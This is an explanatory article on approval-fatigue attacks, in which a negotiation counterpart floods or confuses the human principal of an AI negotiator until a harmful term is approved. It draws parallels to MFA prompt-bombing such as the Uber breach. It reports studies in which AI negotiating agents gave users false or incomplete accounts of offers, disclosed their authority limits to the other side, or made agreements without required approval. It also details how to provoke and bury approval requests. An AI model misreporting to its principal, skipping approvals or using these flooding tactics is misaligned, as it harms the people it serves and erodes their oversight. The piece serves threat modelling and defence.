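# Approval fatigue caused deliberately by counterparts of AI negotiators

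## How AI negotiators ask their principals for approval

An AI negotiator is a software agent, built on a large language model, that exchanges offers on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The other party, called the counterpart, may be a human or another AI system, and its interests differ from the principal's. Principals rarely give a negotiator unlimited authority. They set out in advance the terms it may accept without asking, called its mandate, and want to be consulted on much of the rest. To consult the principal, the negotiator sends an approval request, which asks the principal to accept or refuse a specific term or deal.

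People who answer many approval requests tend to look less closely at each one. This decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue. A counterpart can cause it deliberately by steering the talks so that the negotiator asks its principal for approval too often or too confusingly. The principal may then approve a harmful term without considering it.

### Where agents negotiate, and with how much authority

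Most known deployments of AI negotiators are in corporate purchasing. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) list Walmart, which uses agents from the vendor Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Boeing and BP, which negotiate purchases through vendors such as Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit. For consumers, an agent called FishBargain haggles on behalf of individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. Agents that buy without bargaining are also spreading. In *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, Shao (2026) describes a service in which companies give an agent a budget and rules for choosing software.

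Companies are still working out how much authority to give AI negotiators, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), and current practice covers nearly the whole range. In Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, employees' agents traded real personal belongings with no human involved in the bargaining. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the procurement startup Lio, told an interviewer that nobody uses a fully autonomous negotiator on day one, according to 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Lio's customers start by having the agent draft a proposal in each round, which a person approves before it goes out. As they come to trust the agent, they let it handle larger purchases alone, first worth thousands of dollars, then tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. Engineers stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions.

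At the shipping company Maersk, an AI system bargains over price and a human expert approves the final agreement, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, 2025).

### One purchase, from mandate to signature

In a hypothetical case, a bakery chain needs 50,000 cardboard boxes a month for a year, and its purchasing manager has an AI negotiator arrange the purchase. The negotiator's mandate allows a price of up to €0.42 a box, payment no sooner than 30 days after delivery, and delivery within ten days of each order. It must refuse any exclusivity clause. It needs the manager's approval to commit more than €250,000 in total or to sign the contract.

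The supplier opens at €0.47. The negotiator counters at €0.38 without asking the manager, because its job is to haggle within the limits. The supplier then says it could accept €0.40 if the bakery bought all its packaging from it. That is an exclusivity clause, so the negotiator refuses, again without asking the manager.

Next the supplier offers €0.40 with no exclusivity, but with a clause that renews the contract for a second year unless the bakery cancels ninety days before the first year ends. The price is fine, and 600,000 boxes at €0.40 come to €240,000, which is under the limit. But the mandate doesn't cover renewal, and a second year would bring the commitment to €480,000. The negotiator sends its first approval request, and the manager refuses the clause.

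The supplier drops it and sends a draft contract containing the line "customary fuel adjustments apply". The negotiator cannot tell whether this would let the price rise above €0.42, so it asks again, and the manager strikes the line out. Finally, the negotiator asks the manager to sign the whole contract. It has now made three reasonable requests for one order of boxes.

A manager with fifty suppliers like this one would have 150 requests to answer instead of only three. Pactum advertises agents that can open fifty renewals at once, or ten thousand.

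### The escalation rule

The rule that determines whether the negotiator acts alone, refuses or sends an approval request is its escalation rule. The bakery's version, applied to every term the supplier proposes and every step the negotiator is about to take, runs in this order:

1. If the term breaks a prohibition, refuse it.
2. Otherwise, if any trigger applies, send an approval request.
3. Otherwise, act alone: accept, reject or make a counter-offer.

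Four things commonly trigger a request for approval, and all of them occurred in the purchase of boxes. The negotiator asks when a value is above a threshold (the €480,000), when a term is outside the mandate (the renewal clause), when its own confidence is low (the fuel adjustments), or when the principal cannot easily undo a step (a signature).

Real systems define the conditions for seeking approval with varying precision. Pactum tells prospective customers that their own team sets price thresholds and acceptable ranges for terms before negotiations with a supplier begin, and that the agent passes a negotiation to a human buyer as soon as it "calls for human judgment". Software can apply the thresholds and ranges directly, but someone has to turn the vaguer condition about judgment into a test it can apply.

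The fullest catalogue of approval triggers comes from outside negotiation. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public documentation. Fifteen of them (71%) had runtime approval, in which the agent pauses mid-task until a person approves or refuses. Some systems pause before every action. Others pause when estimated risk passes a threshold, when a user-written rule requires it, or when the agent's confidence falls too low. The catalogue has no separate trigger for irreversible actions, though in a negotiation the final sign-off that MIT CTL describes at Maersk serves that purpose.

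The 15 of 21 figure covers AI agents in general. The systems that Wang and colleagues name are mostly coding assistants and general-purpose agents, and nobody seems to have counted negotiators in the same way. Liang and Xu say that production procurement systems come with approval layers, escalation protocols and human sign-off, but they don't say how many do. It is a fair guess that approval requests are at least as common in purchasing, where companies had spending limits and countersignatures long before they had agents.

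Systems also differ in the answers they let the principal give. The simplest offer only yes or no. Many add an "always allow" button, which approves the same action from then on, and some let the user edit the proposal before approving it. In a negotiation, an "always allow" button would permanently enlarge the AI's mandate. A manager who pressed it for a renewal clause would not be asked to approve renewal clauses again.

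For the best models, catching bad arithmetic is no longer much of a reason to ask a human for approval. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a quantity and a payment, deliberately leaving out the approval layers and other safeguards of commercial systems. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did.

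Wang and colleagues give a reason for approval requests that better models would not remove. Some decisions depend on facts about the principal that the instructions never mention and the model cannot infer. For example, whether the bakery wants a second year of boxes may depend on a plan to close half its shops. If so, some approval requests will remain however much the negotiator improves, and so will the weakness that comes with them.

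### The attack and its two forms

In an approval fatigue attack, a counterpart deliberately causes the AI negotiator to send so many approval requests, or to word or present them in such a way, that the principal approves a harmful term they would have refused if it had arrived alone and they had had time to read it. A manager who reads a renewal clause carefully and accepts it may have made a bad bargain, but has not suffered this attack.

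Approval fatigue also arises without an adversary. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a programmer asks a coding agent to reorganise a login module and faces dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and outside call. If the programmer approves a dangerous action by mistake, that is bad luck, because nobody chose when the request would appear. A hostile counterpart has a particular term it wants approved, and can choose when to propose it and how to word it.

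A supplier that saves its worst clause for the last afternoon of the financial year falls awkwardly between the two. It exploits the manager's tiredness but did not cause it, so under the definition above this is ordinary sharp dealing. Intent is also hard to judge from the requests alone, because a conscientious supplier with a complicated product may raise as many points as a hostile one.

In one of the attack's two forms, the repeated-request attack, the principal receives the same harmful request repeatedly until they approve it once. It is modeled on the MFA fatigue attack, in which someone who already has a user's password triggers login prompts on the user's phone until the user approves one, as happened in the 2022 breach of Uber. In the bakery's case, the supplier would slightly reword the renewal clause after each refusal and propose it again in the next round. Even if the manager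 knows the clause is bad, the supplier is counting on the manager to approve it once, either through a lapse or to be done with the matter.

In a buried-request attack, the principal sees the harmful request only once, among many filler requests. Filler requests are harmless ones that the counterpart provokes only to add to the principal's load. For example, the supplier proposes twenty changes, of which nineteen are small changes to pallet heights, label colours and delivery windows, and the fourteenth is the renewal clause. The manager may never notice that there was anything to refuse. Approving each of the other nineteen was the right decision, so the habit of approving is easy to acquire.

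A repeated-request attack leaves a series of refusals in the record before the approval, and a reviewer can search for that pattern. But after a buried-request attack, the record shows many approvals and no sign of a dispute. A counterpart can also combine the two attacks by resubmitting a refused clause among many trivial requests.

### What the counterpart controls

The threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, is deliberately narrow. The counterpart controls only the content, number and timing of its own messages and offers. It cannot change the mandate, the escalation rule or the negotiator's instructions and memory, and it can reach the principal only through terms that the negotiator passes on. The negotiator is loyal, meaning that it follows its principal's instructions, reports the counterpart's terms honestly and has no hidden arrangement with the other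 side. It may still be clumsy and send a request that a shrewder agent would have settled alone. But it is not compromised, because every request in the attack is one that the escalation rule, as the principal set it, called for.

Most security writing on this danger assumes that an attacker has already taken over the agent. The clearest example is *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, which sorts hostile online content into six classes by the part of an agent's operation it targets, such as perception, memory or action. The sixth class, "Human-in-the-Loop Traps", targets the person supervising the agent. The paper says such traps might cause approval fatigue, but they work by taking over the agent and turning its output against its user. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and calls the result agent-mediated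 deception.

The evidence for the sixth class, attacks on the human overseer, is thin. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself describes this class as largely unexplored. Neither of the paper's examples involves wearing anyone down with requests: one is AI summaries that repeated ransomware commands as if they were repair instructions, and the other is the possibility of an agent inserting phishing links into its answers.

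*Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, comes closer to the negotiation case. The tenth of its seventeen threats to AI agents is "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which attackers send the people overseeing a multi-agent system so many requests to intervene that they approve in a hurry. This definition does not require a compromised agent. In one of its three scenarios, the attacker breaks into the interface between human and AI, and in another the attacker gradually erodes the overseer's trust through inconsistencies. In the third, excessive tasks, false time pressure and complicated decisions exhaust the reviewers, which would fit a hostile supplier quite well. However, OWASP does not explain how the tasks reach the reviewers, and does not mention bargaining. It also recommends flagging high-risk decisions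 that someone first denied and later approved under suspicious circumstances, a pattern that a repeated-request attack would produce.

Franklin and colleagues recommend defending against a hijacked agent by scanning incoming content for hidden instructions and monitoring the agent's output for abnormal behaviour. But a supplier that openly raises twenty points about pallets, labels and renewal has hidden no instructions, and the negotiator that forwards them is behaving as its principal told it to. A monitor would find little abnormal except the number of requests.

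## Login prompts sent until the user gives in

Criminals and state-backed hackers have broken into well-defended companies by sending login prompts until a user gave in, and both attackers and defenders have described how the attack works. These cases are the closest thing to field evidence of what a hostile supplier could achieve by asking again and again, although a login differs from a bargain in ways that affect the defences.

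### How a push login works

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a user to prove their identity in a second way besides a password. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how push-based MFA works. After the user enters a username and password, the company's login service sends a notification to an app on the user's phone, and the user opens it and presses "approve".

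The prompt goes out only after someone has entered the right password. If a prompt arrives when the user isn't logging in, somebody else probably has the password, and the user loses nothing by refusing.

Anyone who has the password can send login prompts to the user's phone as often as they like. CISA warns of attackers sending hundreds of prompts in a short time, and gives three reasons why users approve one: they press the button by accident, they want the prompts to stop, or they assume that one of the requests must be genuine. Only wanting the prompts to stop is fatigue in the everyday sense. An alert person can still press the button by accident or make the wrong assumption, and more prompts make both more likely.

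### The Uber breach of September 2022

Uber's *Security update* (2022) gives the company's account of how an attacker got in. Malware on a contractor's personal device exposed the contractor's Uber password, which the attacker probably bought on the dark web. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. These requests kept the attacker out at first. "Eventually, however, the contractor accepted one", Uber wrote.

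That one approval let the attacker into the contractor's account and, from there, into several other employees' accounts, which gave the attacker wider permissions in tools such as Slack and G-Suite. InfoQ's *Multi-Factor Authentication Fatigue Key Factor in Uber Breach* (2022) adds that the attacker scanned the internal network and found a script containing an administrator's credentials for the system that stored Uber's login secrets.

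The attacker announced the breach to the whole company on Slack and made some internal sites show employees a graphic image. Uber said the attacker also downloaded Slack messages and data from a tool for managing invoices. It said it found no sign that the attacker had reached users' accounts or the systems behind its apps.

A London jury found that a teenage member of the hacking group Lapsus$ was responsible for the attack on Uber, which prosecutors said caused nearly $3 million in damage (Insurance Journal, 2023). The judge had found him unfit to plead, so the jury decided only whether he had done the acts (*Arion Kurtaj v R*, Court of Appeal, 2025).

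### Volume or persuasion

In a conversation reproduced by CSO Online (2022), the attacker described sending the contractor login prompts for over an hour and then messaging him on WhatsApp, posing as Uber's IT department: "Told him if he wants it to stop he must accept it." The contractor accepted, and the attacker added their own device to the account.

Uber's update does not mention WhatsApp. CSO Online wrote that Uber had only partially confirmed the attacker's story, but some coverage mixed the two accounts. Dark Reading's *Uber*, for instance, puts the WhatsApp message in the middle of its summary of the company's statement, as if Uber had reported it. The WhatsApp claim seems to rest entirely on what the hacker told security researchers, though it doesn't contradict Uber's version. A hacker seeking credit had a motive to embellish, but Uber was also only four days into its investigation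 and had good reason to keep its statement short.

If Uber's account is complete, the contractor gave in because of the repeated prompts alone. If the attacker's account is true, the contractor resisted them for more than an hour and gave in only after the attacker lied. But the lie probably depended on the prompts. A stranger who knew about them would sound like someone from IT, and an offer to make them stop was attractive only because they kept coming.

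Evidence from other break-ins suggests that attackers often sent prompts without telling such a lie. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry that heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, describes how the groups flooded employees with prompts, sometimes late at night, until they said yes. The board reports that attackers posed as help desk staff and urged approval in only "a few cases". It doesn't report how often either method worked, so the review doesn't show how much persuasion adds.

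In a chat quoted by CSO Online, a Lapsus$ member advised, "Call the employee 100 times at 1am while he is trying to sleep", and said the employee would "more than likely accept it". The member added that there was no limit on the number of calls. This is a criminal's boast, not a measured success rate, but others have used the method too. SecurityWeek's *High-Profile Hacks Show Effectiveness of MFA Fatigue Attacks* mentions an attack on Cisco and a Russian state-backed group that used the method against governments and businesses.

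Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, told Dark Reading that attackers either send frequent prompts in the middle of the night or spread fewer of them over several days. The slower approach is less tiring for the user, but each prompt is easier to mistake for a real one.

A hostile supplier could easily imitate the WhatsApp message. The Uber attacker needed a second channel and a false identity to explain the login prompts, but a supplier could attach a reason to its renewal clause, such as "this is the last point holding up the contract", and a loyal AI negotiator would pass it on to the manager with the request.

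### Typing a number instead of pressing "approve"

Weinert (2022) reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, before repeated prompts have worn them down. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, used "simple approval" to mean any prompt that users can accept without information from the login screen. That includes prompts that require a PIN, because a PIN helps show who is holding the phone but has no connection to the login they are approving.

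Weinert doesn't say in the post how many users Microsoft studied or how. Taken at face value, the figure means that an attacker with 500 stolen passwords could expect about five approvals after sending each user one prompt. A user's chance of approving at least one prompt rises as more arrive, but measuring fatigue would require the approval rates for later prompts, such as the tenth or the hundredth, and the post doesn't include them.

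Microsoft's main remedy was number matching. The login screen displays a two-digit number, which the user has to type into the phone app to approve the login. When an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so a contractor who gets prompts at one in the morning doesn't have it and can't approve the request, however badly they want the prompts to stop. Each attempt also generates a new number, so, as CISA notes, sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker.

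Microsoft also offered "additional context", which adds the app's name and the login's approximate location to the notification. Weinert wrote that in studies of live customer environments the two measures together "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled".

The claim comes from a company describing its own product, without figures, and doesn't separate the effect of the number from that of the context. It is still believable for attacks that rely on volume alone, because a tired user can't complete an approval without the required information.

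An attacker who can talk to the user can get around number matching by sending them the number. Weinert acknowledged this and said that users shouldn't accept a number that reaches them through a separate channel. If the Uber attacker's story is true, he was already messaging the contractor on WhatsApp and could have included the number in the same message. It is unclear whether the contractor would have found that more suspicious than a request to press a button.

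CISA treats number matching as a stopgap. It urges organisations to adopt phishing-resistant MFA, such as hardware security keys, which respond only to the genuine site and leave no remote prompt for a user to approve. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended the same change. It also found that organisations using app-based or token-based MFA had been especially resilient, and it was more worried about codes sent by text message or voice call than about push prompts.

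CISA also advises companies to investigate refused prompts, which may mean that someone has stolen a password, and to train employees to report unexpected ones. Microsoft automated part of this. When a suspicious login fails at the phone prompt, its system can mark the user as at risk and require a new password, so the stolen one no longer triggers prompts.

By 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had made the basic idea behind number matching a requirement. In an older method, the phone and the login screen each receive a code, and the phone asks the user to approve if the codes match. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025, final text of volume SP 800-63B-4) describes this method as "no longer considered acceptable" because users may press approve without comparing the codes. NIST says fatigue attacks have shown that this happens.

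Under the new rules, the user must transfer the code from one device to the other. An "approve" button with no code therefore does not comply, and neither does picking the right code from a short list, because the user might guess it. NIST requires a code of at least six digits, compared with two in the design that Weinert described. It also recommends but does not require limiting how many push notifications a service sends.

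### Whether the attacks persist

Prompt bombing, another name for the MFA fatigue attack, was still in use in 2025. According to DomainTools' summary of Verizon's 2025 breach report, it appeared in 14% of social engineering incidents, in which attackers manipulate people. Phishing appeared in 57% and pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story, in 30%.

Attacks on the MFA step look rare in Microsoft's data for the same year. More than 97% of identity attacks relied on guessing passwords in bulk, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. The two figures are compatible because automated guessing produces enormous numbers of attempts, most of which fail, while an attacker can send prompts only after obtaining a working password.

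Attackers have since put more effort into persuasion. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes growing use of voice calls and other mobile techniques that catch people off guard during the working day. Criminals can now rent software for this. Okta, which sells login services, describes kits in *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) that capture a victim's credentials while an attacker talks to them on the phone. The kits also display web pages that match the caller's story, giving the victim a reason to approve the MFA request.

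Number matching does not stop these callers. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* ("vishing" is phishing by voice) describes a kit whose operator can adjust the pages in near real time to suit each victim's type of MFA, including push notifications with number matching. Presumably the page shows the victim the number from the attacker's own login attempt. Weinert had left this gap to users' good sense. It is also the more worrying development for negotiation, because the counterpart is already talking to the other side and supplies much of the explanation that reaches the principal.

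### How far the parallel with negotiation holds

A counterpart that repeats a harmful request expects much the same thing as the Uber attacker did, that the user will eventually give in, but it takes less risk. A supplier that does this hasn't broken into anything, though it may lose some goodwill and perhaps the deal.

Researchers at the security company GoSecure, quoted by CSO Online, observed that some users don't notice fraudulent login prompts because "they approve similar notifications all the time". Companies can strengthen this habit by logging people out too often, which makes genuine prompts more frequent. A purchasing manager who approves dozens of reasonable terms a week probably develops a similar habit.

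A mistaken approval may be easier to correct in a negotiation than in a login attack. The Uber attacker claimed to have added a device immediately, which would have given them lasting access from a single approval. In the cardboard box purchase, the manager still has to sign the finished contract and could strike out the renewal clause then, if they notice it.

The largest difference is that an employee should always refuse a login prompt they did not start, but a manager cannot refuse every unexpected request from the negotiator. A company can teach the employee's rule in one sentence, and following it takes no close reading. The other side's proposals cause many of the negotiator's requests, but most of those proposals are legitimate, and refusing them all would leave the bakery without boxes. The manager therefore has to read each request to find out whether it is legitimate, and fatigue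 makes that reading less careful.

A refusal is also weaker evidence of an attack in a negotiation. CISA can tell companies to investigate denied prompts because people have little reason to deny their own logins, but refusing an offer is routine. To stop the requests at their source, the bakery would have to restrict what the supplier can propose or find another supplier, whereas a company can change the stolen password.

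Number matching itself transfers poorly to AI negotiation. It works because whether a login prompt is genuine depends only on whether the user started that login, and the number lets software check this. Whether to approve the renewal clause depends on whether the bakery wants a second year of boxes, which matching a number can't establish.

A negotiator could still make the manager type "€480,000" before approving a commitment of that size. This might prevent an accidental tap, and would show that the manager had at least seen the figure. But it would work more like Microsoft's PIN than like number matching, since a manager can copy a figure without considering whether the company should spend the money.

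The login cases are also relevant mainly to the repeated-request attack. Every prompt the attacker sent to the Uber contractor was harmful, so the right answer was always to deny it. The closest login equivalent of a buried-request attack is a malicious prompt that happens to arrive among an employee's genuine ones, but the attacker doesn't create the genuine prompts.

NIST's reason for rejecting compare-and-approve prompts also applies to negotiation. The manager is supposed to compare a proposed term with what the company wants before pressing the approval button, but a tired manager may skip the comparison. For logins, NIST could require people to copy a code instead. In a negotiation, the manager still has to make the comparison, because the purpose of the request is to get their judgement.

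## How a counterpart provokes approval requests

Someone with a stolen password can send login prompts straight to the user's phone, but a supplier can reach the purchasing manager only by making proposals that the negotiator's escalation rule turns into approval requests. A supplier that wants to wear the manager down therefore has to make proposals of that kind, which are common in ordinary bargaining.

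### What the counterpart can influence

The escalation rule determines whether the negotiator acts alone, refuses or asks for approval. It depends on the term under discussion, the mandate, the negotiator's confidence that it understands the term, and the record of what the two sides have already agreed. Only the principal sets the mandate, but the counterpart can influence the other three inputs without changing the rule itself. It chooses the term whenever it makes a proposal, can lower the negotiator's confidence by writing unclearly, and can change the record by reopening a point that seemed settled.

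The counterpart can also work out roughly where the rule applies. If a negotiator answers price offers within seconds but takes an afternoon over a renewal clause, it has probably asked somebody. Some negotiators reveal the limit themselves. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight language models as agents for people with refunds to claim, bills to dispute or used goods to sell. In 0 to 20% of negotiations, depending on the model, the agents told the other side how far they could go without asking.

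How easily a counterpart can provoke approval requests depends on whether the approval rule applies to every offer or only to offers the negotiator wants to accept. One of Liu's simulated clients, Ethan, wants a hospital to reduce a bill of $5,450. His agent may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask before agreeing to anything above that up to $3,600, and must never go higher. The hospital can make repeated offers in the middle range without causing a request, as long as the agent prefers to keep haggling.

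*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a negotiation in which the simulated user had told the agent to bring back any concrete counteroffer. If Ethan had given that instruction, a hospital coming down from $3,600 in $10 steps could cause 95 approval requests before it reached $2,650.

### Moves that make the negotiator ask

The simplest way to trigger a spending threshold is to offer a discount for a larger order. In the cardboard box purchase, the supplier might propose €0.39 a box if the bakery takes 60,000 a month instead of 50,000. That comes to €280,800 over the year, above the manager's limit of €250,000. The negotiator should ask the manager, because the discount may be worth having and the manager reserved decisions of that size. If the manager refuses, the supplier can try 58,000 boxes and then 56,000, which also exceed the limit.

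A high opening price may keep the talks near a threshold for longer. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate car purchases with ten terms each. The final agreements followed the first price proposed much more closely than the agents' priorities. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may be harder to steer.

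A supplier can even more easily propose terms that the mandate does not mention, such as a loyalty rebate, a recycling scheme or free storage. The negotiator cannot assume these terms are allowed, and refusing everything new would mean losing good offers, so it has to ask the manager. No manager can list every possible term in advance, so the supplier will not run out of new ones.

Ambiguous wording can be read in at least two ways, one of which would break the mandate. "Delivery within a reasonable time" could mean eight days or twenty. A sensible negotiator asks the supplier to clarify first, but the supplier can reply with another vague phrase. Eventually the negotiator has to ask the manager, because a wrong guess would bind the bakery.

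A clear term can also leave the negotiator unsure. Suppose the supplier wants to switch to a thinner grade of cardboard. The negotiator can look up the thickness, but whether the boxes will survive depends on how high the bakery's shops stack them, which only someone at the bakery knows.

Finally, the supplier can change a term that both sides had already agreed. The manager approved only the earlier wording, so a careful negotiator asks again. Similarly, in Liu's benchmark, an agent that settles in Ethan's middle range commits a breach unless a previous approval covers that amount. Changing agreed terms suits a repeated-request attack particularly well, because each small rewording gives the negotiator a legitimate reason to ask the manager again about a clause the manager has already refused.

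One proposal can require more than one decision from the principal. In another negotiation that Pan and colleagues reproduce, two agents divide camping supplies. The other side makes a single counteroffer, and the user approves it at the agent's request. When the agent then accepts the deal, the software asks the user to approve exactly the same terms again, although neither agent was trying to create work.

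Negotiators sometimes fail to ask for approval when they should. The models that Liu tested made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23% of negotiations. This is a serious fault, but negotiators that skip required approvals also pass on fewer filler requests. As negotiators get better at following their escalation rules, counterparts will be able to provoke approval requests more reliably.

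### Trivial requests and confusing requests

A trivial request takes only a few seconds to read, so a counterpart has to provoke many of them to have an effect. Each one uses up a little of the principal's time and gives them another occasion to press "approve". A confusing request takes much longer to understand, so the counterpart needs fewer of them. If a manager spends 20 seconds on each trivial request and five minutes on each confusing one, thirty trivial requests take as long as two confusing ones.

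The two kinds lead to different mistakes. After thirty changes to pallet labels, the manager may approve the next request without reading it. If a clause refers to two definitions and an appendix, the manager may read every word and still approve it without understanding the consequence.

Confusing terms are also dangerous because the negotiator has to explain them to the user and may get them wrong. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents gave their users false or incomplete reports in about 13% of negotiations, even though the games involved at most three kinds of item. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one case, the other side offered two hats, but the agent reported an offer of two hats and a ball. The user approved the deal as reported, but refused the real one when the software displayed its exact terms.

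More requests also give agents more chances to make such errors. When Pan and colleagues removed the final approval step for four of the models, the share of negotiations in which agents misled their users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%. The experiment did not vary how complicated the terms were, so it is only a reasonable guess that agents would make more false reports about a 40-clause contract than about a division of hats and balls.

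### A contract with 40 clauses

Suppose the bakery chain is now negotiating a year's supply of flour. The two sides have agreed on a first draft of the contract, which has 40 clauses. Under clause 31, the supplier pays if contaminated flour forces the bakery to recall its bread.

The supplier then sends five revised drafts, each changing 12 clauses, for a total of 60 changes. Fifty-nine are harmless, such as moving a delivery window by an hour, replacing a contact address or altering the format of an invoice. The seventh change in the last draft adds a sentence to clause 31 under which the bakery accepts any flour "in all respects" unless it rejects the delivery within 48 hours. A laboratory test for contamination may take longer than that, so the bakery would often accept the flour before it knew there was a problem. The added sentence shifts most of the liability to the bakery without using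 the word "liability".

Under a strict escalation rule, the negotiator asks the manager about every change to an agreed clause. The manager receives 60 requests. The liability change is the 55th, and the manager has correctly approved the 54 before it.

Under a looser rule, the negotiator asks for approval only if a change breaks a numerical limit or moves a cost or risk from one side to the other. Suppose five of the harmless changes meet that test, including one that makes the bakery pay a small deposit on pallets. The manager then receives six requests, one of which is for the liability change.

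But this count assumes the negotiator recognises that the new sentence affects liability. The sentence appears to be about inspecting deliveries. If the negotiator treats it as a change of procedure, it accepts the sentence without asking the manager, who then receives only five requests, none of them about liability. The strict rule at least guarantees that the change reaches the manager.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) measured a similar gap for coding agents. A strict rule sent 88% of harmless actions to a human reviewer, while a looser one sent 26%. At those rates, the 59 harmless changes to the flour contract would produce about 52 requests under the strict rule and about 15 under the looser one. These percentages show only that a large difference is plausible for contracts, because Turan tested computer commands and deliberately chose many that were hard to classify.

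Turan also found no setting of the rule that caught every dangerous action without stopping nearly all the harmless ones. It is unclear how strict a company should be. When language models playing three different reviewers labelled the same 125 actions, the cautious reviewer rated 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Two purchasing managers might disagree just as much about which contract changes deserve their attention.

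### What one more request costs each side

If the supplier's own AI agent drafts the revisions, each change might cost the supplier a cent in computing. If the manager earns €45 an hour and needs two minutes to consider a change, each decision costs the bakery €1.50. The 60 changes would then cost the supplier €0.60. They would cost the bakery €90 under the strict rule, or 150 times as much, and €9 under the looser one, or 15 times as much. These prices are invented, but even with fairly large errors in them, the bakery would still pay more.

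Language models have made the imbalance worse. Until recently, a supplier that wanted to make 60 changes had to pay a lawyer or a salesperson to write them, and that person got tired too. Now the drafting is nearly free. Liang and Xu mention one competition in which AI agents conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. The bakery's negotiator has become just as cheap to run, but the manager's decisions still take as much effort as before.

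Delay is a more serious drawback for the supplier, because it doesn't get paid until the bakery signs. In Liang and Xu's experiments, AI agents took 2.98 rounds on average to reach agreement, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The extra rounds destroyed 21 to 34% of the value the two sides could have shared. That figure depends on a delay penalty that Liang and Xu chose as a stress test, so it does not measure what a day's delay costs a real flour mill. A supplier can avoid most of the delay by putting all its filler into a few messages, as in the flour example, where five messages carried 60 changes.

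The supplier also risks annoying the bakery into buying elsewhere. This risk probably restrains most suppliers today, and it is weakest when the bakery has few alternatives or has nearly finished a long negotiation.

### Older forms of the same tactic

The buried-request attack has a version in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side hands over documents the other has requested. A company with one damaging memo can deliver it among 100,000 harmless pages. In 1980, rule-makers amended Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to discourage this. A party must hand over documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or organise and label them to match the request. The advisory committee cited an American Bar Association report, which found it "apparently not rare" for parties to mix critical documents with others on purpose.

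Retailers have done something similar with prices. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison, in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009), studied shops that sold computer memory through a price comparison site called Pricewatch. Some listed a memory module for $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch responded by requiring every shop to offer basic shipping at a capped price. The shops also attracted customers with cheap, low-quality modules and then tried to sell them better ones.

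Competition does not necessarily solve the problem. *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (Bruce Carlin, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which firms may make their prices more complicated as the number of competitors rises, because confused customers are the ones who still overpay.

These precedents show that respectable businesses will bury information or make it unclear when they benefit from it. In those cases, a judge or a website operator could set rules for both sides. A private negotiation like the bakery's has no such authority, although the bakery, unlike a defendant in court, can walk away.

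An AI negotiator can compare 60 drafts of a contract without getting tired, and pressure that works on people may not work on it. Liu found that false deadlines made no measurable difference to how faithfully the agents served their clients. The principal is therefore now a better target for a counterpart that relies on exhaustion, and the counterpart can reach them by triggering the escalation rule.

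### Telling a flood from honest bargaining

A long list of changes is weak evidence that a counterpart is causing approval fatigue deliberately, because legitimate changes look the same as ones made only to trigger approval requests. A flour mill's legal department may review the contract after the sales team has agreed to it, its insurer may demand new wording, and its warehouse staff may want different pallets.

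AI agents make it harder to judge how much activity is normal. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's experiments took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and reached more efficient deals, so extra rounds may be a sign of competence. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents with a user to consult made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents without one. A company that supervises its negotiator should therefore expect longer talks even with a friendly supplier. In about 1% of negotiations, agents also proposed or accepted terms that were not up for negotiation, such as a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed future work, although nobody had planned to confuse the other side.

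Even a reasonably good warning sign would mostly flag innocent suppliers. Suppose 10 suppliers in 1,000 are flooding the bakery, and all 10 send at least 50 changes. If only 5% of the honest suppliers send that many, they add about 50 more companies. An alarm set at 50 changes would then be wrong about five times out of six.

Some patterns are more suspicious than a large number of changes. A supplier might move a delivery time from nine o'clock to ten and back again, or drop a dozen demands as soon as the negotiator questions them. Filler is worthless to the supplier, who has no reason to give anything up for it. The negotiator could therefore test for filler by asking for a small concession in return for each change. But honest suppliers also abandon minor demands to get a deal done, and a hostile one can make concessions for a few pieces of filler to look sincere. Asking for explanations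 helps even less, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any change.

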